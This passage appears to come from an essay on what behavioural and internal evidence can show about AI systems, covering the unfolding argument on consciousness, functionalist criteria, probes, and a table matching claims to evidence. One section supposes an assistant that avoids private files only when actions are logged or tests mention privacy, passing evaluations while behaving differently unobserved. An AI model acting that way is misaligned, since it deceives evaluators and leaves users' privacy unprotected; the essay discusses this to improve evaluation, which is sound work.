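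Scientists learn what people experience from what they say and do, and the unfolded network would say and do exactly the same as the original. If its reports count as evidence, a theory that denies it any experience is wrong. If they don't, it is unclear what could test the theory. *Formalizing Falsification for Theories of Consciousness Across Computational Hierarchies* (2020) similarly argues that the process that supposedly generates consciousness need not correlate with any particular input-output behaviour.

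Scientists can use recordings and interventions, not just behaviour, to find out whether a network is recurrent, as they did for the loop and chain that He and colleagues matched. But recording more units doesn't show whether recurrence is necessary for consciousness. *Falsification and consciousness* (2020) explains that falsifying a theory means finding a mismatch between the experience it predicts and the experience a subject reports. If the theory implies that the unfolded network's reports are worthless, there is nothing to compare its prediction with.

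Recordings are more useful in people, because nobody seriously proposes that a human brain is an unfolded network. If reports of seeing something came and went with feedback in the brain, that would support the theory for human brains. Applying the theory to a feed-forward computer program that gives the same reports takes a further assumption, which brain studies alone can't test.

Functionalists, who hold that mental states depend on what a system's states do, can reject Integrated Information Theory itself. *Integrated Information Theory and Isomorphic Feed-Forward Philosophical Zombies* (2019) argues that a measure of consciousness must be the same for any two systems whose state transitions match. For state transitions to match, the systems must have the same outputs, and their internal states must correspond one to one and follow each other in the same order.

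Two units, a and b, are enough to show how wiring can differ even then:

| | Rule for a | Rule for b | Sequence of states (a, b) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First pair | Copy b | Become the opposite of a | 00, 01, 11, 10, then 00 again |
| Second pair | Flip if b is 1 | Flip every time | 00, 01, 10, 11, then 00 again |

Both pairs go around a cycle of four states, so exchanging the names 10 and 11 turns one cycle into the other. Each unit affects the other in the first pair, but in the second, a never affects b, so cutting the connection from a to b changes nothing and the pair has no integrated information. The functionalist criterion does not allow any measure of consciousness to distinguish the two pairs.

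A supporter of integrated information theory can reject that criterion. *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* (2025) says that the theory allows two systems to be functionally equivalent without having the same experience, even when all their state transitions match. It adds that critics have challenged the unfolding argument on practical, methodological and philosophical grounds.

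Not all functionalists agree that matching behaviour is enough. In *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism*, Ma and Kanai (2026) point out that a lookup table and a recurrent system can give the same outputs over a range of inputs. They propose two conditions for any computational property that could matter for consciousness. The property must belong to the system itself, however an observer labels its states, and it must consist of variables that constrain each other, which an evaluator can check by intervening. Ma and Kanai regard these conditions as necessary but not sufficient, and they don't say which of the structures that meet them produce experience. Evaluators can use the conditions to decide what to look for, but finding it wouldn't confirm that a system is conscious.

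### Good behaviour and good goals

Something similar happens when people infer an AI system's goals from its behaviour. Suppose an assistant has access to private files that it doesn't need, and never opens one in 1,000 tests. If the tests are a random sample of the situations in which people will use it, we can say with 95% confidence that it opens such files in less than 0.3% of those situations. At a rate of 0.3%, the chance of it opening none in 1,000 tests would be 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%.

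This conclusion doesn't depend on how the assistant works, as long as it behaves the same in tests as in real use, because any system that opens the files more than 0.3% of the time is likely to fail the tests. But a rate just below 0.3% still means almost 3,000 opened files over a million uses. And if one real situation in 100 is of a kind that the tests never included, the overall rate could be as high as 1.3%.

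A claim about goals also covers untested situations. If the assistant wants to protect people's privacy, it should leave the files alone even when opening them would help with its task and nobody would find out. But an assistant that only avoids logged actions would also pass all 1,000 tests if every test kept a log. An assistant that avoids private files only because the test instructions mention privacy would pass too. The results are evidence against an assistant that opens files freely, but they don't favour a desire to protect privacy over the other two explanations.

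As with the agents that relied on guardrails, the evaluator has to remove these cues from some of the tests. Cherep and colleagues give a human example of the same problem. Two negotiators win the same discount for their clients, one by looking for shared values and the other by making threats. Anyone who sees only the discount would rate them equally, but they would probably behave very differently with an opponent who can't be frightened.

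Friedman and Duede (2026) argue in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that looking inside the system doesn't settle the matter either. Their main example is belief. Philosophers distinguish believing something from accepting it, which means treating it as settled for some practical purpose. A lawyer might accept that a client is innocent for the length of a trial without believing it. Belief responds to evidence and stays the same across contexts, while acceptance can change with what is at stake. A probe trained to separate true statements from false ones could succeed whether the system believes the true statements or only accepts them. The probe might also have learned to detect what most people believe, if that matches the truth throughout the training data.

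Friedman and Duede conclude that evaluators need to observe behaviour while changing the evidence and the stakes. They suggest that perfect access to a model's internals may be neither necessary nor sufficient to find out whether it has desires. I think they are right that a probe alone is not enough, but observing behaviour in new contexts, like any other test, leaves further contexts untested. Internal evidence can help evaluators choose which contexts to test. If an intervention showed that the assistant's decision depended on whether a log was running, the evaluator would know to vary logging in the next test.

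### Matching the evidence to the claim

A claim about performance requires the least evidence, only right-or-wrong marks on a fair sample of questions. To claim robustness, the evaluator also has to edit the questions, as Luo and colleagues did, and check that the answers change only when they should. *Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency* (Kim and Kim, 2026) recommends the same kind of comparison.

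Kim and Kim also warn against taking every correction as a sign that the system learned from its mistake. Two systems may both fail at first and succeed after feedback. One may have changed the part of its answer that the feedback showed to be wrong, while the other kept guessing until something worked. To tell these apart, the evaluator can check which part of the answer changed and give both systems the same number of attempts. Kim and Kim say such tests still don't identify the complete internal mechanism.

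Claims about encoded information usually require recordings, except when the information can be inferred from the answers. If everything that affects the output passes through one layer, anything we can infer from the answers must already be encoded in that layer.

Lam-Muir (2026), in *Behaviour Is an Incomplete Measure of Reasoning Development*, shows how far a model's encoded information can differ from its behaviour. A small transformer had to follow chains of relations between entities, and Lam-Muir used probes to look for the answers to questions it couldn't yet answer correctly. When the questions used abstract symbols, a probe identified the right answer out of 40 possibilities 10.2% of the time, compared with 4.6% for an untrained network. When they used English-like sentences, it was right 5.6% of the time, which is more than double the 2.5% expected from uniform guessing but only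 0.8 percentage points above a baseline that allows for how common each answer was (4.8%).

Lam-Muir also stresses that a probe may read information that the network doesn't use, as with the second unit of network B. Claims about causal use and circuits therefore require interventions.

The evidence needed for a claim about architecture depends on the feature. Logits can reveal the minimum width of the last hidden layer. To show that a feedback loop exists, an evaluator has to intervene on two units and find that each affects the other. Only the code or a reliable record of how the system was built gives the complete layout.

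For each kind of claim, the table gives an example, the weakest projection that could support the claim, and a rival that the evaluator has to rule out. An evaluator who knows how the system was trained may be able to rule out some rivals in advance.

| Claim | Weakest projection that could support it | Rival to rule out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Performance: it gets 90% of such questions right | Right-or-wrong marks on a random sample of these questions | A system that has memorised the test questions |
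| Robustness: it copes with changes of wording | Answers to versions of each question with different wording | A system that relies on a cue present in every tested version |
| Encoded information: this layer carries x2 | Recordings of the layer, or the answers if they reveal x2 | A network whose layer carries only something that usually goes along with x2 |
| Causal use: the output depends on the unit that holds x2 | The output when the evaluator changes that unit | Network B, which holds x2 in a unit that its output ignores |
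| Circuit: these three heads, and no fewer, carry the answer | The output after interventions on these heads and on every smaller set | A network in which two heads are enough |
| Architecture: it contains a feedback loop | The activity of two units when the evaluator changes each in turn | An unfolded copy with separate units for each time step |
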